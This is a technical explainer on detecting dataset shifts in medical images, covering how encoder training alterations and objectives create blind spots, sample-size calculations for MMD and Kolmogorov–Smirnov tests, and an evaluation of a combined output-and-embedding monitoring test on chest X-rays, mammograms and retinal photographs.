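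Style can be predictable from an embedding even when the encoder has discarded it, because style may depend on content. In a simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the learned embeddings explained 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content and 80% when it depended on content, even though the theorem applied in both cases. Mammography has a similar dependence, because the machine uses a higher exposure for a thicker breast. An embedding that recorded only thickness would predict the exposure fairly well, but it would not change if the hospital raised the exposure for every woman. So a test on an embedding may fail to detect a change in a property even if that property can be predicted from the embedding.

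A further experiment used computer-generated pictures of objects such as teapots and hares under coloured light. After training with colour distortion alone, the embeddings explained only 1% of the variation in the background's colour. After training with small crops alone, they explained all of it but none of the variation in the object's position, as the theory suggests. Yet training with small crops also removed the object's own colour from the embeddings, even though cropping doesn't change that colour, perhaps because the background was enough to match the copies. After training with both alterations, the embeddings again captured position, explaining 69% of its variation. The list of alterations used in training is therefore only a rough guide to what an encoder ignores.

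### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues measured the loss of information directly by training small networks to predict, from a picture's features, which alteration a program had applied to it. For three of the four tests, they first added the tested alteration to SimCLR's training.

| What the network predicted | Chance | Before the projection head | After the projection head |
|---|---|---|---|
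| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Angle of rotation (four options) | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edges only | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

After the projection head, accuracy was at chance for rotation and not far above chance for noise. Most of the information about rotation and noise was still present before the head, so discarding the head keeps much of it. Greyscale remained easy to recognise even after the head, although SimCLR's training included random conversion to greyscale.

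The head may also preserve information but make it harder to extract. *Substance or Style* (2023) reports that a wide two-layer network applied to SimCLR's projection recovers details of the alterations that a linear classifier misses. In the most detailed prediction task, the wide network improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied rotation with MoCo, another contrastive method. A linear classifier on MoCo's features identified which of four orientations a picture had with 61.1% accuracy. When they added random rotation to MoCo's training, this fell to 43.3%, and object recognition accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

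One of their checks fits the usual explanation poorly. They rotated both copies of a picture by the same angle, so the network no longer had to ignore rotation to match them, but accuracy on rotation rose only to 45.5%. Part of the loss may have a simpler cause: a network that sees cars at every angle equally often has little opportunity to learn which way up a car normally is.

### How many images a smaller shift needs

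If an encoder is perfectly invariant to a change, the test's power equals its false alarm rate, usually 5%, however many images the hospital collects.

Real encoders are rarely perfectly invariant, and then the question is how many images the test needs. Take one number in the embedding and suppose that the new scanner moves its mean by $d$ standard deviations. With $n$ images in each set, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 times this amount. For the difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true shift has to lie another 0.84 times this amount above it. So

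$$d=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes 16 images in each set. If the encoder's training has shrunk the shift to a tenth of a standard deviation, detecting it takes about 1,570 in each set. With only 16, the test would detect the smaller shift about 6% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm.

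A weaker response to brightness doesn't always reduce $d$, because $d$ is a ratio. If differences in anatomy still make the number vary as much as before, dividing its response to brightness by ten also divides $d$ by ten. But if the number varied only with brightness, its spread would also be divided by ten, and $d$ would stay the same.

The required window also depends on the size of the reference set. With 2,000 reference images, detecting a shift of 0.1 with 80% power takes a window of about 1,290 images. With fewer than about 785 reference images, no window is large enough to reach that power, because the reference average is too uncertain.

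The same formula shows that a network can lose most of its information about an alteration and still be useful for monitoring. If two groups form bell curves of equal width whose means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the best classifier is right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. SimCLR's 59.6% for added noise after the projection head then corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.49. A difference that small is a poor basis for judging a single picture, but a test with 67 pictures in each set would have 80% power. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test uses only the feature that best reveals the noise, which Chen and colleagues' network learned from labels. An MMD test combines all the numbers in the embedding, and variation in the others can mask the shift.

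### Simulated alterations and real scanners

The common alterations resemble clinical changes, but each lacks something that a real change would usually bring with it.

| Alteration in training | Clinical change it resembles | What the alteration lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | Exposure of an X-ray | A lower dose also makes the image noisier |
| Blur | Focus of a slide scanner, or movement by the patient | Real blur can vary across the image or run in one direction |
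| Colour | Staining of tissue | Stains bind to particular structures, so each can change separately |
| Left–right flip | Laterality, meaning which side of the body appears where | A change in the share of left and right breasts also changes which women are in the sample |
| Crop | Field of view | A wider view shows anatomy that the old images never contained |

When the dose changes, an encoder could ignore the change in brightness but still respond to the change in noise. Conversely, some blood-cell encoders are robust to simulated stain changes but still fail on images from a real scanner.

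Contrastive training may also preserve traces of a scanner, because both copies of a picture come from the same camera, while the other pictures in the batch often come from different ones. If the alterations don't erase a camera's characteristic sharpening or noise, recording it helps the network match the two copies. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, give this explanation for why the DINO family of encoders is less sensitive than others to camera and processing traces but not fully invariant to them. In medicine, the effect should be strongest when the training images come from many hospitals, because if they all came from one scanner, its traces would not help tell them apart.

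Measurements on newer encoders support both the original idea and its limits. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders, including DINOv2, MoCo v3 and Google's SigLIP 2. They trained linear classifiers to predict which camera took each photo and how the photo was later processed, such as how strongly it was compressed. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing. The gaps were smaller for camera properties, and on some of these a self-supervised encoder did best. In the camera tests, Ramos and colleagues covered 95% of each image so that the classifiers couldn't rely on its subject, and the results were still clearly better than chance.

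These encoders differ in many ways besides their alterations, so Ramos and colleagues also trained a CLIP-type model with and without DINOv2's colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. With the alterations, the model retained much less information about processing. It also retained less about real camera settings, but this drop was smaller and inconsistent. The alterations can't be the whole explanation, since the original SigLIP was trained without strong alterations and still retained relatively little information about compression.

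Stojnić and colleagues report a similar comparison for a network trained on labels. Adding the three alterations reduced accuracy at recognising the compression setting from 37.3% to 30.7%, where chance is 16.7%. Accuracy at recognising the camera's maker fell from 23.8% to 21.4%, where chance is 11.1%. The alterations therefore removed about a third of the network's advantage over chance for compression and about a fifth for the maker.

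These results all come from everyday photographs, and neither study tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In medical images, encoders trained with SimCLR do detect many acquisition shifts. The training alterations are therefore only a reason to suspect a blind spot. The hospital can check for one by altering half of a set of reference images and testing for a shift between the two halves. If possible, it should also compare images of similar patients from the old and new scanners, since a simulated change leaves out much of how a real scanner change affects images.

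### Ways to reduce the blind spots

One remedy is to test an earlier layer. Stojnić and colleagues divided a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photos into five blocks and tried to predict processing settings from the output of each. Accuracy was already high after the second block, rose again after the third, and then fell, so a middle layer may work better than the first or last. But when they made compression strongly predictive of the training images' labels, accuracy kept rising to the last block. Middle layers may also be less sensitive to semantic shifts, such as a new disease, so a hospital that uses one should probably test the last layer as well.

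A simpler precaution is to use the features from before the projection head. Most released encoders come without the head, but some software returns the head's output by default. The SimCLR results for rotation and noise show that the difference can be large.

A third option is to train an encoder to keep the altered property. Xiao and colleagues gave their network several projection heads. One learned to ignore every alteration, as usual. Each of the others was trained to distinguish copies that differed in one particular alteration, such as rotation, while ignoring the rest, so the layers shared by all the heads had to retain information about every alteration. Accuracy on rotation was 65.2%, compared with 61.1% for ordinary MoCo trained without rotation, and accuracy on objects fell by less than one percentage point. But the hospital would need to train its own encoder and decide in advance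 which properties to keep.

Some researchers want encoders to ignore the scanner, because a classifier that does so should work in more hospitals, and some have retrained pathology encoders to do this. Stojnić and colleagues trained a single linear layer to remove traces of compression from a frozen encoder's output. In the network described above, the layer also lowered accuracy at recognising the camera's maker from 23.8% to 19.4%, although its training used no information about cameras. If a vendor adds such a layer to make its classifier more robust, tests on the resulting embeddings may become less sensitive to many kinds of scanner change.

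The easiest remedy is to test a few simple image statistics alongside the embeddings. Average brightness, contrast, and the typical difference between neighbouring pixels take almost no computation, and the hospital can measure them at full resolution, before resizing averages out the noise. If a new exposure setting moves average brightness by one standard deviation, 16 images in each set are enough to detect the change with 80% power, even if the encoder ignores brightness.

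Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that tests five statistics and the embeddings can keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% by dividing the cut-off by six, which raises the number of images needed in this example from 16 to about 24. The main weakness of image statistics is that somebody has to think of the right ones. Average brightness, for example, is the same for an X-ray and its mirror image, so detecting a flip requires another statistic, such as the difference in brightness between the left and right halves.

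## How the training objective changes what an image encoder notices

Besides the alterations, the training task also affects what an encoder notices. A network trained to predict class labels needs only the features that separate the classes, and one trained to match images with captions needs only the features people tend to mention in captions. A self-supervised encoder has no labels or captions to narrow its features in this way.

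Much of the evidence comes from research on image generators and their usual quality measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID uses embeddings from Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A lower FID is supposed to mean more realistic and varied pictures.

### Class labels and the Fréchet Inception Distance

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated why FID sometimes disagrees with human judgement. They tested portraits, among other images, because ImageNet has no class for people or faces. They added a single generated portrait to a set of 49,999 others and calculated which parts of it most influenced FID. These parts were typically outside the face and matched the ImageNet class the network assigned to the picture, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard".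 In pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several classes, the influential parts were more often on the animal.

They then tried to lower FID without making the pictures any better. From 250,000 generated portraits, they drew 50,000 in a way that matched the Inception features of real portraits as closely as possible. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, but the selected pictures did not look clearly better than the others. Much of this fall is unsurprising, since they had optimised the selection against Inception itself. The results for the other three encoders are more informative:

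| Encoder | Training | Fall in Fréchet distance, portraits | Range over five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet labels | 66% | 42–72% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 37% | 17–42% |
| SwAV | Self-supervised | 13% | 6–17% |
| CLIP | Captions | 4% | 4–11% |

The selection did not use ResNet-50, but ResNet-50's distance still fell far more than SwAV's or CLIP's. This suggests that two networks trained on the same labels emphasize many of the same features. CLIP's distance fell by about 40% in another comparison, where the images visibly improved, so its small fall here is probably not because it barely responds to any change.

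The selection did change the mix of pictures, so a shift test that responded to it would not be wrong. In monitoring, however, incidental objects can dominate the distance and mask a change in the main subject. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a case like this when they compared two face generators, StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN. The two had similar FIDs, although Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted. Its developers had used an ImageNet classifier in training, which probably led it to reproduce the incidental features that lower FID. With CLIP embeddings, its distance was clearly larger than StyleGAN2's. *BRICS* (2023) reports the same pattern for the related Projected GAN, which had the lowest FID of the methods compared but the largest distance in CLIP's embeddings.

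Changing the distance does not solve this problem. The selected portraits also lowered the *Kernel Inception Distance*, an MMD on the same Inception features, by about as much as they lowered FID.

### Human judgements of generated pictures

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared these distances with human judgement on a larger scale. They generated 100,000 pictures with each of 41 models, covering small everyday images, ImageNet classes, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers, judging one picture at a time as real or generated. The study measured a model's realism by how often participants mistook its pictures for real ones or real pictures for generated ones.

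No common measure based on Inception features correlated strongly with these human error rates, except on the small images. Diffusion models, the type behind most current picture generators, fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they tied with others. Yet FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks, an older type. Distances based on DINOv2, a large CLIP model or the masked-reconstruction encoder MAE agreed much better with people's judgments, and Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2.

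Two of their other results matter for shift tests. For any given encoder, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice between the two distances. Encoder size also mattered. Distances computed with a smaller CLIP model, the same size as the one Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used, agreed poorly with human judgments, even though the model had the same training task as the larger one.

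In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues proposed replacing both FID's encoder and its distance. Their measure, CMMD, is the unbiased Gaussian-kernel MMD defined earlier, computed on CLIP embeddings. As *M3-Score* (2026) summarises their case, FID can contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and improve when the pictures are distorted, while CMMD behaves consistently. Since they changed the encoder and the distance together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The near-identical rankings found by Stein and colleagues suggest that the encoder contributed most. *M3-Score* also warns that CLIP's training on natural images doesn't equip it to assess medical ones.

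FID is still used despite these criticisms. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) calls it ubiquitous and reports CMMD alongside it. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) makes another complaint, that even a better encoder yields a number that doesn't explain what differs between the two sets of images.

Agreement with human judgment is also a questionable standard for a monitoring encoder. A faint grid pattern from a new detector would not make an X-ray look fake, but it could mislead a classifier. An ideal encoder for rating image generators could ignore such a pattern, but a hospital would want its monitoring encoder to detect it.

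### Defects and unfamiliar classes

More recent comparisons test fine detail directly. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for manufacturing defects in photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, with only one normal example of each kind for training. They digitally pasted fake defects onto the normal examples, kept the encoder frozen, and trained a small network to turn the embeddings of each altered picture back into those of the original. For a new photograph, the defect score is the average of the ten largest changes this network makes to the embeddings of individual patches.

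The table gives the results for six encoders. *AUROC* is the probability that a random defective item scores higher than a random normal one, so random scoring gives 50%. The last column shows how well the system located the defects.

| Encoder | Training | AUROC | Overlap with true defect regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 96.1% | 92.8% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 95.2% | 92.5% |
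| DINO | Self-supervised | 88.3% | 87.8% |
| SigLIP | Captions | 87.8% | 71.1% |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.0% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet | Labels | 73.1% | 75.6% |

The two caption-trained encoders were worst at locating defects, which fits the idea that captions rarely mention small flaws. But the original DINO beat SigLIP by only half a point at detecting defects, so captions alone don't explain the ranking. CLIP's score also depends on the method. WinCLIP, an earlier system that uses CLIP to compare pictures with text prompts, reached 92.8% on the same task, so CLIP's embeddings contain more information about defects than its 79.0% score suggests. The choice of layer mattered too. For DINOv3, the tenth of twelve layers worked best.

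In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether frozen encoders can separate pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from pictures of other things. For the self-supervised encoders, they scored each picture by its distance to the nearest ImageNet embeddings. For the caption-trained encoders, they used the best of four scoring methods. Even though this choice favoured the caption-trained encoders, at a cut-off that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures, an average of 54.23% of the unfamiliar pictures passed as familiar with the caption-trained SigLIP, compared with 29.27% with the self-supervised DINOv2. On two collections of harder pictures, they report a much wider gap, 77.17% for SigLIP against 8.9% for DINOv2. The 8.9% figure is suspicious because DINOv2 should not do better on the harder pictures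 than on the easier ones.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap between DINOv2 and CLIP to how much detail each learns. CLIP learns from captions, which describe a picture as a whole, while DINOv2's training combines self-distillation with filling in hidden patches. In a plot of 11 similar classes, DINOv2's embeddings formed clearer groups than CLIP's. Another possible explanation is that DINOv2's training pictures included ImageNet, without the labels. A further experiment avoids some of this uncertainty by comparing the same network before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made it worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures in three of the four easier collections.

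These studies score one image at a time, while a shift test compares sets. If an encoder places defective products far from normal ones, many defects in a window will also shift its average. When most images in the window have shifted, even a mediocre encoder can detect the change with few images. Suppose that the defect scores of normal and defective products follow bell curves of equal width. CLIP's AUROC then corresponds to a gap of 1.14 standard deviations between the two means, and DINOv3's to 2.49. If every product in the window were defective, a test on the average score would have 80% power with about 12 images in each set for CLIP and 3 for DINOv3. If one product in ten were defective, the test would need about 1,300 images in each set with CLIP and 320 with DINOv3.

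Single-image scores detect rare defects much better than the test on the average does. If one product in a hundred were defective, the test on the average would need about 26,000 images in each set, even with DINOv3. A single-image cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of normal products would catch about 80% of the defective ones. If the share of women among a hospital's patients rises from 50% to 60%, a test on sets can detect the change, but a single-image score can't, because no single X-ray is unusual.

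The rankings may also not carry over to an MMD test. Zhai and colleagues used a trained network and the ten most affected patches, while an MMD test usually has no examples of the shift and only one vector per image, which a small defect may barely change.

### Groups that only one encoder separates

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overall similarity score for two encoders does not identify the features they share. *KODA* (Wu, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) offers a more specific comparison by searching for groups of images that cluster together under one encoder but not under another.

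KODA starts by embedding the same $n$ images with both encoders, A and B. For each encoder it computes a matrix, $K_A$ or $K_B$, of the similarities between all pairs of images, usually with a Gaussian kernel. It then looks for a list of weights $x$, one per image, that solves

$$\max_x\; x^\top K_A x\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^\top K_B x\le\epsilon,\quad \lVert x\rVert=1$$

The expression $x^\top K x$ adds up the similarities of all pairs, each multiplied by the weights of its two images. It is large when the heavily weighted images are similar to one another. For example, if two images have a similarity of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and each has a weight of $1/\sqrt2$, the expression is 1.9 for A and 1.1 for B. With a limit $\epsilon$ of 1.2 on the value for B, this pair would be allowed and would be a good candidate for a group that appears only under A.

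KODA computes the leading eigenvector of $K_A-\lambda K_B$ for different values of $\lambda$ and keeps the best eigenvector that satisfies the limit. It then finds further groups by repeating the search in directions orthogonal to the solutions already found. A person looks at the images with the largest weights to work out what each group has in common.

Wu and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2 on human and animal faces. On the human faces, the search method, KODA, found groups that DINOv2 clustered strongly and CLIP only weakly. Automatic clustering of the DINOv2 embeddings matched these groups with a score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.25 for the CLIP embeddings. KODA selected the groups because the encoders disagreed on them, so these scores do not describe faces in general. On the animal faces, KODA found some groups that DINOv2 clustered more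 strongly than CLIP and others that CLIP separated but DINOv2 scattered, so neither encoder's groupings simply contain the other's.

They also ran KODA on ImageNet's dog breeds without using the labels. Its top three groups closely matched the three breeds on which the two encoders' similarities differed most. This is a useful check that the search works, though not an independent one, because both results come from the same similarities. Switching from a Gaussian kernel to cosine similarity changed the groups, and they were less stable with 2,000 images than with 16,000.

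Such groups matter for monitoring because of a simple property of MMD. Suppose that a group's share of the images rises by $\delta$ and nothing else changes. If $G$ is the distribution of the group's embeddings and $R$ that of all the others, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{old},\text{new})=\delta^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(G,R)$$

If a group's share of the images goes from 10% to 20%, the squared MMD between the old and new images is only 1% of the squared MMD between the group $G$ and the remaining images $R$. If the encoder scatters the group among the other images, $\mathrm{MMD}(G,R)$ is close to zero, and the test has almost no power to detect the change. A hospital choosing between two encoders could run KODA on its reference images to check whether either encoder scatters a group the hospital cares about.

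### Object category, captions, texture and layout

Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture most influence the Fréchet distance under each encoder. The last column of this table is an inference from their maps and the training methods, and they did not test it.

| Training task | Encoders | Most influential parts | Shifts a test might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting class labels | Inception-V3, ConvNeXt | The object that matches the predicted class | Changes in anything without a class of its own |
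| Matching captions | CLIP | A few main objects or features, such as beds, eyes and lips | Changes in texture or small details |
| Self-distillation and filling in patches | DINOv2 | The layout of the whole picture, with some emphasis on the main objects | Changes in colour or blur like those in its training |
| Filling in hidden parts only | MAE, data2vec | Textures and shapes across the picture | A new kind of object with familiar textures |

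ConvNeXt is newer than Inception and was trained on more images and more classes, but its maps had the same narrow focus, so more labels did not solve the problem. The last row fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found that MAE was much worse than DINOv2 at recognising unfamiliar classes.

A self-supervised encoder can still miss important parts of an image. The maps for SimCLR and SwAV often left such parts out, and SwAV's maps resembled those of the label-trained networks. However, Stein and colleagues used an older type of network for these two than for DINOv2, CLIP and MAE, so the training task may not be the only cause. Most of these comparisons have the same problem, so the table is more useful for choosing which shifts to simulate on a hospital's own images than for choosing an encoder outright.

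## Detection rates for known shifts in medical images

Measuring a test's power requires data known to contain a shift. Roschewitz and colleagues made such data by resampling collections of X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. All but one of their networks were ResNet-50s, and two of these had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, one with class labels and the other with SimCLR. These two differ in little more than their training task, unlike the encoders in many comparisons.

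### Making shifts by resampling

| Dataset | Images | Task of the monitored model | Shifts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA Pneumonia | Chest X-rays that radiologists relabelled | Pneumonia | Prevalence, share of women |
| PadChest | Chest X-rays from Spain, two scanners | Pneumonia | Prevalence, share of women, scanner |
| EMBED | Mammograms from the US, six scanners | Breast density, four classes | Prevalence, scanner |
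| RETINA | Retinal photographs from three public collections, some taken with phones | Diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) | Prevalence, source of the images |

Each shifted window differed from the original data in one proportion. In PadChest, for example, 51% of patients are women, and the shifted windows had 25% or 75%. In other windows, the share of images from the Philips scanner went from 42% to 25% or 75%, or the share of patients with pneumonia went from 4% to 20% or 30%.

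They repeated each experiment 200 times, each time drawing a new reference set and a new window, running the test, and recording whether it raised an alarm. The reference set had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams. The windows had 100 to 1,000 images, or 50 to 250 exams for mammography. With 200 repetitions, a detection rate of 85% is accurate to within about five percentage points. But every repetition draws on the same pool of images, so this margin does not cover differences between hospitals.

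They ran the embedding test described earlier, an MMD permutation test on 32 principal components, with five encoders on every dataset. The encoders were a network with random weights, one trained on ImageNet's labels, the monitored model, a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet, and a SimCLR encoder trained on the same type of medical image as the test data. On the retinal photographs they also tried RETFound, the only network that was not a ResNet-50.

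### What the output test can detect

The output test compares the probabilities that the monitored model predicts. For each class $c$, it computes a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D_c=\max_s\left|F_c^{\text{ref}}(s)-F_c^{\text{win}}(s)\right|$$

Here $F_c(s)$ is the share of images to which the model gives a probability of at most $s$ for class $c$. Each class yields one p-value. To limit false alarms, the program divides the cut-off by the number of classes, a step known as the *Bonferroni correction*. With four classes of breast density, at least one p-value has to fall below 0.0125. (If a model has only two classes, their probabilities add up to 1 and both tests give the same p-value, so the correction makes the test stricter than it needs to be.)

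A short calculation shows which shifts this test can detect. Suppose that a group's share of the images changes by $\delta$, while the predictions for people inside and outside the group stay as they were. Apart from random variation, the statistic is then

$$D_c=|\delta|\,\max_s\left|F_c^{G}(s)-F_c^{R}(s)\right|$$

where $G$ is the group and $R$ is everyone else. If the group is the patients with pneumonia, the maximum on the right is the best Youden's index that any cut-off can achieve, which is large for any good classifier. With an index of 0.7, a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% gives a gap of $0.16\times0.7$, or about 0.11. With 2,000 reference images and a window of 1,000, a gap of about 0.057 is enough for an alarm.

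The result is different if the share of women falls from 51% to 25%. To produce a gap of 0.057, the predictions for men and women would have to differ by 0.22 at some point on the scale. There is little reason to expect a pneumonia classifier to score the sexes so differently.

### Which test detected which shift

The PadChest results with 1,000 images fit this calculation. The embedding test in the table uses the SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet. The figures come from the conference version of the study and from Roschewitz and colleagues' reply to its reviewers.

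| Shift in PadChest | Output test | Embedding test |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia from 4% to 20% | 100% | 65% |
| Women from 51% to 25% | 5% | 100% |
| Philips scanner from 42% to 25% | 75% | 100% |

The output test raises an alarm for the change in sex 5% of the time, about as often as it would with no shift. It raises an alarm for the scanner change 75% of the time, which suggests that the two scanners' images receive different pneumonia scores. That difference could come from the scanners themselves or from differences between their patients.

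The other datasets gave similar results. On both chest X-ray collections, the output test detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of scanner shifts, while the embedding test detected at least 80% with every encoder except the random one. The output test did better on prevalence shifts. With 1,000 images, the embedding tests detected fewer than half of these on average. A likely reason is that pneumonia changes only part of an X-ray, while patients also differ in build, age and posture. The embeddings of ill and healthy patients may therefore overlap too much for the tests to detect a modest change in prevalence.

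The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle shifts. The self-supervised encoders detected changes in the share of women 85% of the time on average with 250 images and 100% of the time with 1,000. The monitored model and the encoder trained on ImageNet's labels both failed to detect a fall from 44% to 25% women in the RSNA data, even with large windows. Since the supervised and self-supervised ImageNet encoders had the same architecture and training images, their different results are good evidence that the training method matters.

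The SimCLR encoders detected scanner shifts even though they were trained on recoloured and blurred pictures, probably because a real scanner changes more than colour and sharpness. The SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet did as well as those trained on medical images, and sometimes better with small windows, perhaps because sex and scanner affect general features such as shape and texture. On the retinal photographs, all the self-supervised encoders, including RETFound, performed about equally well.

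Like the embedding test, the output test had a false alarm rate of about 5% on most datasets. Roschewitz and colleagues found a somewhat higher rate on EMBED. They attribute this to the very unequal sizes of the density classes, which can make the predictions in a small random window differ slightly from those in the reference set. But a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test already allows for random differences between samples, so this explanation is incomplete.

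The four images in each exam may contribute to the small excess of false alarms. The paper mentions keeping exams together when shuffling for the MMD test, but the usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value treats all images as independent. If this is the cause, the predictions within an exam can be only weakly correlated, because an intracluster correlation of 0.5 would already give the test for a single class a false alarm rate of roughly 25%.

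### Combining the two tests

A hospital doesn't know in advance which shift will occur, so Roschewitz and colleagues combine the two tests into one, called Duo. Duo takes one p-value per class from the output test and a single p-value from the embedding test, then divides the cut-off by the total number of p-values. For a pneumonia classifier with two classes, Duo raises an alarm if at least one of the three p-values is below 0.0167.

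Across the three PadChest shifts in the table, the average detection rate was 88% for the embedding test, 60% for the output test, and close to 100% for Duo. With 1,000 images, Duo's rate was above 80% for nearly every shift in the study.

MICCAI 2025 published the study along with its peer reviews. One reviewer objected to the claim that Duo performs best overall, since one of the separate tests did better in several settings. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they meant the highest average across shifts. Duo does have the highest average, but it applies a stricter cut-off to each test, so it loses a little power when only one of them responds to the shift. A hospital concerned only about scanner shifts would do better with the embedding test alone.

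### Labelling a shift as prevalence, covariate or mixed

After an alarm, the hospital needs to know what kind of shift has occurred, because the remedies differ. A prevalence shift may require recalibrating the model's probabilities, while a new scanner may require adjusting the images. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore add a procedure that labels each detected shift as prevalence, covariate or mixed.

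The procedure first estimates how common each class is in the unlabelled window. Let $w_i$ be the share of class $i$ in the window divided by its share in the reference set, and let $\hat p(i\mid x)$ be the model's predicted probability of class $i$ for image $x$. The method looks for the ratios that minimise

$$\sum_i\left(\hat P_{\text{ref}}(i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\frac{\hat p(i\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,\hat p(j\mid x)}\right)^2$$

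where the inner sum runs over the $m$ images in the window. The denominator estimates how much more common images like $x$ have become. Dividing by it undoes the shift, after which the average prediction for each class should equal its known share in the reference set. (The study's definition of $w$ has the ratio upside down, but its other formulas need the version given here.)

In the earlier example, the shadow appears in 80% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it, and 10% of the reference patients have pneumonia. If 24% of the window's X-rays show the shadow, the best ratios are 2 for pneumonia and 8/9 for no pneumonia. The estimated prevalence in the window is therefore 2 × 10% = 20%.

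This example applies the whole procedure to a mixed shift in PadChest, in which pneumonia prevalence rises from 4% to 15% and the Philips scanner's share rises from 42% to 75%. The reference set has 2,000 images and the window has 1,000.

1. The program runs Duo. Suppose that both the output test and the embedding test give p-values below 0.0167, so there is an alarm.
2. It estimates the window's prevalence from the model's predictions. Suppose the estimate is correct, at 15%.
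3. It resamples the reference set, whose labels are known, until 15% of its images show pneumonia.
4. It compares the embeddings of the adjusted reference set with those of the window. If they no longer differed significantly, it would label the shift as prevalence only. Here they still differ because the mix of scanners has not been corrected, so it concludes that there is a covariate shift.
5. It repeats the output test with the adjusted reference set. If the difference in predictions has disappeared, the label is "mixed", which is correct here. If it remains, the label is "covariate only".

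In the conference version of the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, the procedure correctly labelled 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts with 500 images or 250 mammography exams. In an earlier, longer version, with 1,000 images, it correctly labelled 85% of mixed shifts on average, but only 77% of mixed scanner and prevalence shifts in PadChest. One possible reason is that the scanner also changes the predictions, so the difference in step 5 may remain even after the program has corrected the prevalence.

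Another weakness of step 4 is that it treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence of no covariate shift. A small scanner effect can go undetected when there are too few images, and the adjustment can reduce the number of images. For example, a reference set of 2,000 images with 4% pneumonia contains only 80 ill patients, so the program can build an adjusted set of at most 533 images without using any image twice.

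### Objections from the reviewers

One reviewer pointed out that the model's outputs might change because the model works poorly on the new data, even if prevalence stays the same. In the shadow example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients still have pneumonia, but a new scanner produces the shadow in 160 of the 900 healthy patients instead of 90. The shadow again appears on 240 X-rays, 80 from ill patients and 160 from healthy ones, so the procedure again estimates a prevalence of 20%, although the true figure is still 10%.

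The adjusted reference set has the same proportion of shadows as the window, so the difference in outputs disappears. If the embedding test detects the new scanner, the program labels the shift as mixed. Otherwise, it labels the shift as prevalence only. Both labels are wrong, and acting on either would do harm. A patient with the shadow had a 47% chance of pneumonia before the change and has a 33% chance now, but recalibrating for a prevalence of 20% would raise the model's estimate to 67%.

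A real classifier gives a range of scores, not just two, and a new scanner may alter their distribution in a way that a change in prevalence could not. The procedure is then more likely to give the right label. But like the usual correction for prevalence, it assumes that images of ill patients and images of healthy patients each look the same as before, which is false in a mixed shift.

The same reviewer asked whether a self-supervised encoder might fail to represent some properties of the images. Roschewitz and colleagues answered that all their self-supervised encoders beat the supervised ones on covariate shifts. That result supports their choice of encoder, but the encoder could still miss shifts that they did not test.

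The reviewer also asked why hospitals shouldn't monitor metadata, the recorded facts about each image and patient. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that metadata can't reveal a prevalence shift, or a change in anything the hospital doesn't record. That's true, but they created their own shifts from recorded information about sex, scanner and source. When that information is available, comparing proportions is more efficient. With about 50 patients in each set, it has 80% power to detect a fall from 51% to 25% women. An embedding test is most useful for changes that nobody has recorded.

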